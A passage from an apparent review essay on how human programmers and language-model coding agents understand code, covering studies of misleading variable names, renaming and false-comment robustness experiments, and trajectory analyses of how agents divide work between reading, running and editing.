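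The names had a different effect in `replaceChars`, which swaps individual characters. Suppose its `searchChars` argument is "abc" and its `replaceChars` argument is "xyz". The method turns every "a" into "x", "b" into "y" and "c" into "z", so "cab" becomes "zxy". Three of the four developers who started with the original names concluded from the names alone that the method replaced one whole string with another, which would leave "cab" unchanged. One changed their mind after examining the code further, but the other two kept the wrong answer. Everyone who started with single-letter names got it right.

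A method called `abbreviateMiddle` gave a similar result. Its integer `targetSting` (a misspelling of "targetString") held a length. Of the developers who had the original names throughout, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while all those who started with letters in place of names succeeded. This suggests that trying to understand the code first protected them from the misleading names. It doesn't show that code is better without names, because the groups were very small and the developers who started with letters eventually saw the same names. Avidan and Feitelson had not picked these methods for their bad names, and were surprised to find problems in half of them.

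Names can also lead programmers away from the right code. Sherwood and Murphy, in *Reducing Code Navigation Effort with Differential Code Coverage*, observed six professionals with five to twenty years' experience working on unfamiliar Java systems. One task was to change how a program wrote a number to its output. Six of the methods and classes on the path to the relevant code had "read" or "input" in their names, although the program ran them when producing output. The programmers repeatedly followed the path as far as one of these names and stopped. Only two of the six programmers found the method they needed within the 20 minutes allowed. One had followed the program as it ran, and the other had opened a class because its name looked interesting and read far enough to spot a call to `write()`.

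### When experience hurts

If experts rely more on beacons, unusual code should sometimes be harder for them than for novices. *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine, 2013) looked for this effect by asking 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. They averaged two years of Python experience, and 94 had a year or less. Overall, participants with more Python experience did better.

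The clearest exception was a program that started with two lists of numbers. It filtered each list to the numbers within a certain range, printed the results, and then printed the numbers that the two original lists had in common. The correct last line was `[8, 9, 0]`, but 22% of participants wrote `[8]`, the only number that the two filtered lists had in common. More experienced participants were more likely to make this mistake. One participant explained afterwards that comparing the filtered lists had seemed like the next logical step. In most programs it would be, because programmers rarely calculate something and then ignore it.

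In another program, the `+` sign first added two numbers and then joined two pieces of text. This slowed experienced programmers down more than inexperienced ones but did not significantly affect anyone's accuracy.

The rest of the evidence is mixed on whether experience helps. A program called "scope" passed the number 4 to functions with names such as `add_1` and `twice`, which calculated new values but discarded them, so the number stayed at 4. Around half of the participants answered incorrectly, and many gave 22, the result if the functions had done what their names implied. More experienced participants were less likely to make that mistake. When Hansen and colleagues put blank lines before the last statement of a loop, participants read that statement as outside the loop in 59% of answers, compared with 15% without the blank lines, and experience made no significant difference.

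So experience made errors more likely in only one of the ten programs. The paper calls that effect significant but prints the probability as "p < 0.5", presumably a misprint for 0.05. Even at 0.05, one significant result among so many comparisons could be chance. An earlier experiment by Teasley, also summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, found that nonsense variable names hindered novices but had no effect on experienced programmers. Experience seems to help when programmers have already met the particular exception, as they may have in "scope", and to hurt when they have learned only the usual pattern.

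### Why trusted cues get fewer checks

Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to believe an unverified assumption when it seems plausible, checking it looks like a lot of work, and being wrong seems unimportant. They inferred this from their recordings and did not test it, but it fits what other researchers saw. For example, the professionals Sherwood and Murphy studied could have used a debugger, which runs a program one step at a time, to find out which code was running, but they started it only seven times in 18 attempts at a task. Those who used it found stepping through the code tedious.

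All three conditions depend on the programmer's own estimates, which can be wrong for the same reason the assumption can. The programmer who copied the `NCHNGE` line had seen only the delete routine and a short description of the variable. Neither mentioned saving the database, so nothing the programmer had seen suggested that the line mattered elsewhere.

Programmers also find a cue more plausible when similar cues have been accurate before. Someone who has used hundreds of accurately named functions has good reason not to open the next one. One of Avidan and Feitelson's methods, `repeat`, used an unfamiliar library function. Everyone who started with single-letter names read that function's documentation, while those who had the original names all skipped it and still understood the method correctly. The same habit led to the wrong answers about `replaceChars`. Because programmers are less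 likely to check the cues they trust most, they are likely to miss a rare false cue among many reliable ones.

Letovsky and Soloway considered ruling out assumptions through a strict style of programming in which every program comes with a proof of correctness and readers reason only from that proof. They objected that this would make reading slower and more tedious, and that making plausible assumptions is basic to how people understand anything, including ordinary language. A proof might also show that `IREC` is 0 after the line `IREC = 0` without explaining why the line is there. They preferred to make answers so easy to look up that programmers would check their assumptions routinely.

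### What makes a programmer drop a false belief

None of these studies was designed to test what makes people abandon a false belief about code, but they include some examples. Contradictory evidence on the screen was often not enough. Most people who saw a total start at minus 99999 still filled in the blank wrongly. In another of Avidan and Feitelson's methods, `reverse`, a "− 1" in the code meant that the last position in a range was not included. All six developers who started with single-letter names missed this until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. One said he had seen the "− 1" from the start "but did not treat it right".

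Programmers did better when they followed what the program did. In another of Sherwood and Murphy's tasks, a drawing program ignored a command to change the arrow tip at the end of a line. The method responsible, `setAttribute()`, handled the tip at the start of the line but had no code for the tip at the end. Four of the six professionals found this method and then looked elsewhere for code that did not exist, apparently because they assumed that the program was not running `setAttribute()`. They took about two to ten minutes to realise their mistake, and most did so after switching to a way of searching that gave more information about which code ran.

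Confusion can also help if it lasts long enough to make someone investigate. The programmer baffled by `IREC = 0` traced the value and learned its purpose, while the one who immediately thought of a plausible explanation had no reason to look further.

Sherwood and Murphy then built Tripoli, a tool to make this kind of investigation easier. The programmer runs a program twice, once with the behaviour of interest and once without it, and Tripoli highlights the code that ran only the first time. Six less experienced programmers who tried it on some of the same tasks often found the key code faster than the professionals had, and sometimes found code the professionals had missed. They were less successful with the program that had no graphical interface, where they had more trouble choosing two runs that would isolate the right code. A programmer using Tripoli still has to think of a comparison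 that would expose the mistake.

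## Do language models follow a program's logic or its names?

Some of the developers who studied `replaceChars` trusted its variable names over the code in front of them. Language models could easily pick up the same habit, because they learn from vast amounts of code in which most names are accurate. The habit is easier to test for in a model than in a person, because researchers can give a model the same program under several sets of names and it won't remember the earlier versions. In most of these experiments, the model answers a question about code in its prompt without an agent's tools, so it cannot run the code or open another file.

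### The renaming experiment

Researchers change the names in a program consistently, so that the program does exactly what it did before, and see whether the model's answer changes. Take this invented function:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for number in numbers:
        best = max(best, number)
    return best
```

Given the list `[3, 9, 4]`, it returns 9. Here is the same function with misleading names:

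```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        total = max(total, price)
    return total
```

It still returns 9. A model that follows the code will answer 9 both times, while one that relies on the names may answer 16, the sum of the three numbers, for the second version. A third version could use neutral names such as `func0` and `var0`. If a model does worse with neutral names than with the original ones, it has lost a useful cue, and if it does even worse with misleading names, they have probably influenced its answers.

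Some names, such as `max`, can't be changed. Python defines that function outside the program, so a new name would make the program crash or call something different.

The purest test asks the model to predict a program's exact output, which depends only on what the code does. Two common benchmarks are CRUXEval, which has 800 short Python functions written by a model, and LiveCodeBench, whose output questions come from people's solutions to programming puzzles. Models make mistakes on such questions even when the names are unchanged. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest setting got 93.0% of final outputs right for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones, but less than 66% of questions about the program's state partway through.

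### What happens when the names disappear

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) first tested how models summarize code in *When Names Disappear*. They gave GPT-4o a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. The model identified the game and described its rules when it saw the original names, but when the names were obscured, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, obscuring the names lowered GPT-4o's score for class summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o also did the scoring. Scores on LiveCodeBench changed much less, probably because its variable names are typically only about two letters long and revealed little even before they were obscured.

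A person reading the obscured code might have missed the game too. The results for output prediction are more surprising because names should not affect that task. Le, Pham and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed each in four ways, using neutral placeholders, look-alike strings, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and misleading names. On LiveCodeBench, neutral placeholders cut Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 80.2% to 65.3% but DeepSeek V3's only from 99.3% to 98.6%. GPT-4o fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on ClassEval, a difference of two or three programs.

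Memory is part of the explanation. The researchers made new inputs for the same programs so that the correct outputs differed from the published ones. GPT-4o still gave the old published output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, five with look-alike names, and two with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped the model recall answers from its training, so some of its original score did not reflect tracing. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old LiveCodeBench answer, and it still lost 7.5 points when the names looked alike.

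Look-alike names may cause trouble simply because they are hard to tell apart. On LiveCodeBench, all four models did worse with them than with misleading names. A model that mixes up two nearly identical variables has failed to follow the code, but not because it relied on what the names mean.

Models can also be sensitive to changes that don't involve names. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on code that describes computer hardware. Renaming made 19.5% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's correct answers wrong, while adding redundant parentheses made 27.0% wrong. Renaming still raised the model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, because it made more wrong answers right than right answers wrong. Average accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the model was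 following what the names meant. Showing that requires the answers to move towards the meaning of the new names.

### Where misleading names lead the answer

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement with a framework called Face/Off. They compared the original names with names of similar meaning, neutral placeholders, and names from an unrelated "donor" program. The models judged whether a description matched a piece of code, searched for code that fitted a description, summarised code in a sentence, and completed half-written functions. Scores generally fell with neutral names and fell furthest with the donor's names.

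In a further test, each model had to choose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code, one of the code itself and the other of the donor program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with both the original names and neutral ones, so it could recognise what the code did without the original names. With the donor's names, its accuracy was only 76.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 52.4%, barely above chance. The models' summaries also moved towards the donor's description, although they stayed closer to the correct one.

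In one completion task, the original function calculated the mean absolute deviation of some numbers, which is their average distance from their mean. Shen and colleagues renamed the function `even_odd_count` and the variable that held the mean `even_count`. The code still calculated the mean, but GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference between the two counts. With neutral names, it completed the function correctly.

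The researchers then tried to remove the effect. They showed the models examples of renamed code, warned them that names might have been altered, and told them to substitute neutral names before answering. This improved several summaries of code with donor names, but they remained worse than summaries of the original code. The researchers also tried fine-tuning smaller models (training them further on a particular task) using code with neutral names. One of these, CodeT5, improved from 11.7 to 15.0 on donor-named code but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on ordinary code. These scores measure how much wording a summary shares with a human-written description, so they are only a rough guide to whether it is right.

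The effect shrank in a control experiment on 317 variables whose types, such as integer or list, could be determined from the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues renamed one variable at a time and asked for its type. Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They conclude that names matter less when nearby code is enough to determine the answer. That seems right, but the control was also easier than the main experiments because it changed only one name and most of the variables had simple types.

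Face/Off dates from September 2026 but tested older models, mainly GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. None of these four is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working at length before it answers.

### How far step-by-step reasoning closes the gap

Writing out the steps should help a model follow the program's logic. If it works through `add_up` one item at a time, it will record a total of 3, then 9, then 9 again, and the name is unlikely to mislead it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on programs that they had either restructured without changing the result or filled with misleading text. Accuracy at predicting outputs fell by an average of 23.2% when the models answered directly and by 13.8% when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning removed about two-fifths of the loss.

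False comments lowered scores more than removing meaningful names did. In the first version of the paper, Lam and colleagues report that, when models answered directly, neutral renaming lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already named `f`, and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. Comments that contradicted the code lowered them by 12.0 and 16.0 points, respectively.

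Comments can also mislead models in less artificial settings. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments could help models fix bugs, but that comments generated from the buggy code could reinforce the bug. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) describes a Java program that the model CodeLlama translated correctly into C++ until another model added comments containing the word "grid". CodeLlama then declared a variable called `grid` that was not in the original program, and the translation failed some of its tests.

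Lam and colleagues also tried three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were less affected by most of the changes. But a plausible false hint made them write two to three times as much, and in extreme cases QwQ-32B kept repeating the same reasoning without resolving the contradiction.

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) directly compared neutral and misleading names, using 20 short Python and JavaScript functions that 50 computer science students had already attempted. The table shows some of their results alongside the earlier ones.

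| Task | Reader | Original names (% correct) | Neutral names (% correct) | Misleading names (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right description (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| Completing a function (Shen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Predicting output, ClassEval (Le, Pham and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 83.7 |
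| Predicting output, LiveCodeBench (Le, Pham and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| Predicting output (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| Predicting output (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen) | Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best reasoning model in that experiment, behaved much as GPT-4o-mini had in Face/Off. It did just as well without helpful names, but its accuracy fell 12 points when the names were misleading. Most of the drop was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python. Misleading names barely lowered the students' performance as a group, and the most experienced students did better with them. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that advanced programmers relied more on beacons, although this was a small group of undergraduates.

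In a larger set of functions, the models wrote about the same amount of reasoning for their correct answers whether the names were neutral or misleading, so there is no sign that misleading names prompted extra care.

All these models are small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and bigger ones may do better. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested bigger reasoning models and reports that GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original CRUXEval but only about 76.4% after its variables were renamed. Another frontier model held up better, and the average drop across all the models was small. The loss of meaningful names is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 23-point drop, because CRUXEval's functions have uninformative names to begin with and its score fell just as far when the researchers rewrote the code in other ways that didn't change what it does. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had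 memorised part of the benchmark, which has been public since 2024, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

The experiments with misleading names all used models released in 2025 or earlier. They show that reasoning narrows the gap, but they don't measure how much of it remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

Written reasoning also doesn't prove that a model traced the code. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models hints that contained the answer. When a model relied on the hint, it was often confident of its answer near the start of its reasoning, and the remaining steps justified that answer. Those hints were much blunter than a misleading name. But *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, a 2026 paper on how models represent variables, cites an earlier study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which models predicted outputs correctly but explained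 them wrongly.

Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, asked models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, to write out which functions call which and how data moves between variables. The models did this poorly, though they were good at summarising, translating and writing code. Training two open models on the analysis tasks did not improve their coding. This evidence is indirect, because a model might follow one value correctly without being able to write out every call and data flow. Still, it suggests that models of that generation did much of their coding without the kind of tracing that human programmers use.

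### When a name is good evidence

Using names can still be reasonable, because code nearly always calls other code that the reader can't see, and a name may then be the best evidence available. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*

They call the visible code a fragment, *f*. A completion is any program that supplies the missing parts and leaves the fragment unchanged. Most conceivable completions are absurd, so the reader considers only a set of admissible ones, *M*(*f*), such as those that compile, or those in which each function does what its interface promises. A claim *Q* about the fragment can then have one of three standings:

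- *Q* is locally true if it holds in every completion in *M*(*f*).
- *Q* is realizable if it holds in at least one.
- *Q* is locally false if it holds in none.

The billing agent has seen only a call to `get_balance(account)`. If every program that compiles is admissible, the function might delete the account. The name makes that reading unreasonable, which narrows the set of admissible programs, but the set still includes both a version that always reads the ledger and a version with a cache. The claim "every call reads the ledger" is therefore realizable but not locally true, and the agent would be wrong to treat it as settled. Once the fragment includes the function's body, every completion contains the cache, so the claim is locally false.

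Refusing to trust names can also produce errors. Liu and colleagues discuss an AI-generated report to the developers of curl, a data transfer program, alleging that copying a string called `randstr` could overflow a 40-byte space. The code fragment first compares `randlen` with the size of that space and stops if `randlen` is too large, but it doesn't include the function that sets both values. If `randlen` is the length of `randstr`, as the names suggest, the copy is safe. A version of the missing function that returned a false length could still compile, and it would allow the overflow. When shown such a version, GPT-5 rejected it as inconsistent with how that kind of function ordinarily behaves. The real function behaves as the names suggest, so the report was a false alarm.

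But conventions have exceptions, and some facts that matter never appear in a name. Liu and colleagues asked a coding agent running GPT-5.4 to build working demonstrations of 12 bugs that people had wrongly reported in curl. It failed for eight, as it should have, but for the other four it built demonstrations that relied on unrealistic assumptions. One of these involved `storebuffer`, a function that writes a character without checking whether there is room. Its callers check for room before calling it, but the function's own code doesn't show this. When the researchers added the missing facts to the prompts, the agent no longer produced any of the four demonstrations.

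The framework clearly explains what a name can contribute, but not how much weight a particular name deserves. For a language model, the admissible set is whatever the model treats as plausible.

### When the visible code contradicts the name

The same definitions separate reasonable reliance on names from the kind that should worry a developer. `add_up` calls `max`, whose body isn't shown, and trusting that name is sensible because Python's `max` is well known and programmers rarely redefine it. The body of `add_up` is shown. As long as `max` has its usual meaning, every completion returns 9 for `[3, 9, 4]`, and a model that answers 16 has followed the name `add_up` instead of the code.

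Many of the losses in these experiments are reasonable. The grid arithmetic in the Minesweeper class does not fully determine that the program is a game, so a model that summarises the class less well without its names has lost information. In another part of Face/Off, Shen and colleagues moved the names of external functions away from where the code used them, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at matching code with descriptions fell from 79.3% to 75.5%. The prompt did not include the bodies of those functions, so their names were the obvious clue to what they did.

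The completion example is less clear evidence that models follow names over logic, because the function's name was the main clue to what the missing lines should do, even though an existing line contradicted it. The mistakes in choosing between two descriptions and predicting output are clearer evidence, since the visible code was usually enough to work out the right answer.

Ordinary programs rarely expose this weakness. When names are accurate, following them gives the same answer as tracing the code, so a high score can't show which the model did. Face/Off's donor names are also far more misleading than most names in real software, so its results don't show how often models go wrong in everyday work. A nearly accurate name such as `get_balance` is a more realistic danger. An agent that opens that function has the caching code in its prompt but may still write its edit as if the cache were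 not there.

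## How do coding agents divide their work between reading, running and editing?

The renaming experiments mostly gave the model the relevant code and no way to run anything. A coding agent has to find the code first, and it can often run a program instead of reading it. The agent's trajectory records each of these choices, so researchers can count them across far more tasks than they could watch people do.

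### Turning a log into a list of actions

Raw trajectories are hard to compare because every scaffold offers different tools. One agent opens a file with a dedicated reading tool, while another prints it with a command. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a parser that translates both into the same kind of action. They applied it to 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and settings) covering 117 models. The tasks came from recent work on open-source projects, mostly in Python.

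The parser looks at each tool call together with its output and compares it with a set of patterns. An agent working on the invented billing service might produce these actions:

| Tool call | What it does | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn "get_balance" .` | Lists every line that contains the name | Search |
| `sed -n '1,40p' accounts.py` | Prints the first 40 lines of a file | Read |
| A short Python script that rewrites part of `charges.py` | Changes the program | Edit |
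| `pytest tests/test_charges.py` | Runs a file of tests | Test |
| `git diff` | Shows what the agent has changed so far | Inspect changes |

To check the parser's accuracy, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions. Where at least five of the six agreed, the parser matched their label for the type of action 82.4% of the time, but for the kind of file change (creating, editing or deleting) only 68.8% of the time. No person labelled the sample, so small differences between agents mean little.

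The labels also don't record what the agent learned. Printing `get_balance` counts as one read whether the agent then traces the body or registers only the name. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) sorts sequences of actions into close reading, skimming and tracing, but these categories also depend on where the agent looked.

### How much of the work is reading

On realistic tasks, agents look at code much more often than they change it. Badertdinov and Golubev examined eight set-ups of recent Claude Opus and GPT models in one general-purpose scaffold. Reading files made up 26% to 32% of the agents' actions, and changing files made up 11% to 16%. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two smaller models 22,714 times on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

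How agents divide their work depends on the task. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) gave six agents artificial exercises, such as passing a new parameter through a chain of functions. The exercises were designed to require many edits, and edits made up 36% of tool calls. Another 22% read code, 14% analysed it (for example, by listing which functions call which), 11% searched and 8% tested. The agents made 69% of their reading calls and 56% of their analysis calls before the first edit.

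Agents often avoided close reading by writing a script. In one exercise, they had to work out which of several blocks of code would run, and the answer depended on a loop with up to 200 steps. Models without tools became less accurate as the loop grew, but agents could run it. Scripts kept the agents' accuracy close to perfect in most of the exercises, however large the program was. The student who deleted the ISBN field also avoided close reading, by letting the compiler find the code that used it.

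A script helps less when the question has no mechanical answer. Balepur and colleagues also gave agents two classes that did nearly the same thing but were written differently, and asked them to move everything the two had in common into a shared parent class. As the classes grew from 5 lines to 200, accuracy fell and the number of analysis calls rose sharply. The agents rarely broke the program. Their usual mistake was to leave too much code duplicated because they hadn't found the few lines that really differed. At 50 lines per class, giving matching variables the same names helped more than removing any other superficial difference, which suggests that agents still rely on names even when they have tools.

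### Equal scores, different habits

Two agents can solve about the same number of tasks in quite different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations that had the same scaffold, different models, and solve rates within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and reading, and the number of test runs. Every pair differed reliably on at least two measures, and 58 of the 60 differed on at least three. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers split repeated runs of one configuration into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1% of the time.

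Two agents with equal solve rates may have solved different tasks, so the researchers also looked at individual tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fixed a problem in the ytmusicapi library in all five attempts. Opus averaged 67.2 actions, with 25.4 for exploring or reading and 6.6 test runs. Sol averaged 11.6 actions, with 4.6 for exploring or reading and 4.6 test runs. But Sol did not necessarily read less code. In one run it printed up to 800 lines of a file with a single command, while Opus cut off a search after 20 results.

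On another task that both models always solved, Opus tested the feature it had changed and then ran the project's whole test suite, while Sol ran one relevant test and stopped. The edits were right, so the extra testing made no difference to the score, but it would have mattered if an edit had broken something elsewhere.

The scaffold strongly affects which tools an agent uses. In the general-purpose scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 used dedicated tools for 5.5% of its reads and 37.0% of its edits, and shell commands or scripts for most of the rest. In Claude Code, the figures were 90.5% and 92.4%. These figures don't show that the scaffold changed how much code the model examined. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared the same models in two scaffolds, one with about 350 characters of instructions and the other with 5,602. The agents did almost the same amount of validation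 in both, 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, changes the amount of work as well. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks at several levels:

| Average per run | Low effort | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
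| Changing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

More than half of the additional actions were exploring and reading, while the small rise in test runs could be due to chance. The agent also became much more likely to review its changes at the end. This review can catch a mistake in the edit, but a list of changed lines won't show that `get_balance`, which the agent did not change, returns an old balance.

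### Running code to learn a fact

Agents also run code for reasons other than testing. An agent may need to know what a web service returns or which version of a library is installed, and the quickest way to find out is to run code that checks. Monperrus calls such code a "probe", and studied 29,260 trajectories that one developer's agents produced between February and October 2026. In one, an agent ran a short program that created a channel in the messaging service Telegram and printed the response. The agent saw where the response gave the channel's identifier, and wrote code to extract it.

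Of the roughly 1.36 million lines of code that the agents wrote, 25.8% were in probes, programs that they ran once and never saved. By contrast, the professionals whom Sherwood and Murphy observed seldom started a debugger, even when they were stuck.

Monperrus then estimated how much of the code that agents kept depended on facts learned by running something, by tracing distinctive text such as long numbers and names like `channel_id`. If such text first appears in the output of a run and the agent later writes it into a file, the edit counts as dependent on execution. In the Claude Code sessions, 11.6% of edits qualified. Only 0.12% matched when Monperrus compared edits with output from unrelated sessions, so coincidence explains few of the links.

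Edits that copied something from a run's output contained 27.9% of the lines, which Monperrus presents as the minimum share of kept code that agents learned by execution. The true share could be higher, because an agent that adds an error handler after a crash may copy nothing from the output. But the count includes every line of an edit even if only one value in it came from a run, so the share of lines that depend on an observed fact may be much smaller.

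Another 31.4% of edits used text that first appeared when the agent printed existing files through the shell. Monperrus attributes the remaining 57.0% to the agent's prior knowledge, but this category includes edits based on anything the agent read with a tool other than the shell. Opus 4.7 did most of its reading with Claude Code's dedicated reading tool, so these edits should not all be treated as guesses. The agents worked for a single researcher whose standing instructions asked for tests and executable checks, so other developers' agents may run code less often.

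A probe can also miss the belief that matters, as the single call to `get_balance` on a quiet account did.

### What agents read besides code

Agents can also rely on what people or other agents have written about a program. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions containing 94,813 events. Only 3.2% of the events involved documentation, though more than half of the sessions included at least one such event.

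Most of the documents were written for agents or by them. Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, accounted for 35.4% of the documentation events, and working notes, such as plans and logs, for 25.1%. API references, which describe how to call a library's functions, accounted for 1.3%. After a failed test, build or tool call, agents read documentation first in 5.4% of cases and code first in 31.0%.

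Agents rarely ran a test soon after reading documentation. Agents ran one within three events of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere in the same sessions, and the difference remained after Gao and Chen controlled for the stage of the work. Three events is a short window, though, and agents often followed one document with another. Gao and Chen also found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. Agents may have done so in their reasoning, which tool calls don't show.

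These figures leave out docstrings, websites and any instruction files the scaffold loads automatically, so agents see more documentation than Gao and Chen could count. An agent that opens the file containing `get_balance` gets the misleading docstring along with the code, but the study would not record this as a documentation event.

### Does reading before editing lead to success?

Several studies connect early investigation with better results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on tasks that only one of them had solved. In a Django task, Prometheus succeeded after working out how the project normally handled the kind of value involved, while the other two agents built complicated fixes for the wrong problem. In a task from Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, Prometheus identified the problem correctly but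 kept gathering context until it hit a limit, and never produced a fix. Two cases can't establish whether early investigation generally improves results, but the Pylint case shows that an agent can also investigate for too long.

Mehtiyev and Assunção had much more data, with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that all attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78), and those that spent more of their steps on validation solved more (0.50). One agent was an exception, solving about 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

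These agents also differed in the strength of their models. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, solved more than 78%, and one of them took about nine steps on average before editing. The newer model was also better at many other things, so waiting to edit may not explain its higher score. Littman, Letovsky and colleagues' experiment with the personnel database had the same weakness, because its programmers chose their own strategies and may have differed in other ways too.

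Comparing one agent's successes with its own failures removes that problem but introduces another, because the tasks now differ in difficulty, which can affect both how the agent works and whether it succeeds. On an easy task, a clear problem report may lead the agent straight to the right function, where a single edit makes the test pass. A hard task may require far more reading and still end in failure. This probably explains why Balepur and colleagues found that runs on SWE-bench Verified with more reading and analysis were slightly less likely to succeed (a correlation of −0.20). The correlation doesn't show that reading code makes an agent worse at changing it.

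Mehtiyev and Assunção found that whether successful runs are longer or shorter than failed ones depends on the comparison. For each agent, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. When they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were 10% longer on average. These results are compatible because harder tasks take more steps and stronger models may be more persistent. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, found that browsing made up a larger share of successful runs by ten older agents, but differences in task difficulty and between models could also affect this result.

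A better test would keep the model and tasks the same and vary only how much the agent reads. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) partly does this by giving agents the same tasks in paired versions of the same code. The number of times agents returned to a file differed by about a third between versions, but the pass rate differed by less than one percentage point. However, agents may return to a file just because they lost their place, and the number of different files they read hardly changed.

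Reading the right file is often not enough. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, between 59% and 81% of failed attempts had changed the right files. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each needed only a small change to one file. The best agents found that file every time. One task concerned matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on some screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reopened the figure. The agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it in four display files, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Like the developer who had `propertiesChanged` on the screen and scrolled past it, the agent had the relevant code in view, but it drew the wrong conclusion about what to change.

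### How well the human labels fit

There is little sign that agents are systematic in the strict sense of tracing a whole program before changing it, since nine steps before the first edit cannot cover a project like Django. Many of the stronger agents would qualify in the looser sense of getting an overview first. "As-needed" describes their scope better, because they search for code that seems relevant and read that, much as Koenemann and Robertson's experts read less than a third of a short program. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) cites evidence that agents may explore too little of a codebase. But the studies of agents here count actions, and none reports what fraction of the program the agent read or whether it followed values from one function to another, so we can't compare them directly with the human results.

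The best agents came closest to the developers Robillard and colleagues called methodical, who searched broadly, read selectively and then edited with a plan. The weakest began editing almost at once, which even the as-needed programmers in the human studies did not do.

People also change strategy to suit the job. Singer and Lethbridge's engineer read narrowly to fix a bug and broadly to add a feature. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reviews research finding that developers change how they read depending on the task and context. Agents seem to have more fixed habits. Badertdinov and Golubev correctly identified an agent configuration from among 111 in 85.1% of attempts, using only a profile of its actions on other projects, though differences in the tasks may have helped. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that six representative agents made their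 first edit at about the same point whether the fix was large or small.

That doesn't prove that agents ignore what a task requires. As the matplotlib task shows, the size of a fix doesn't reliably show how much an agent must understand. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, and Balepur and colleagues' agents generally read and analysed more as the exercises got larger. Agents may therefore start in a fixed way but vary how much work they do afterwards.

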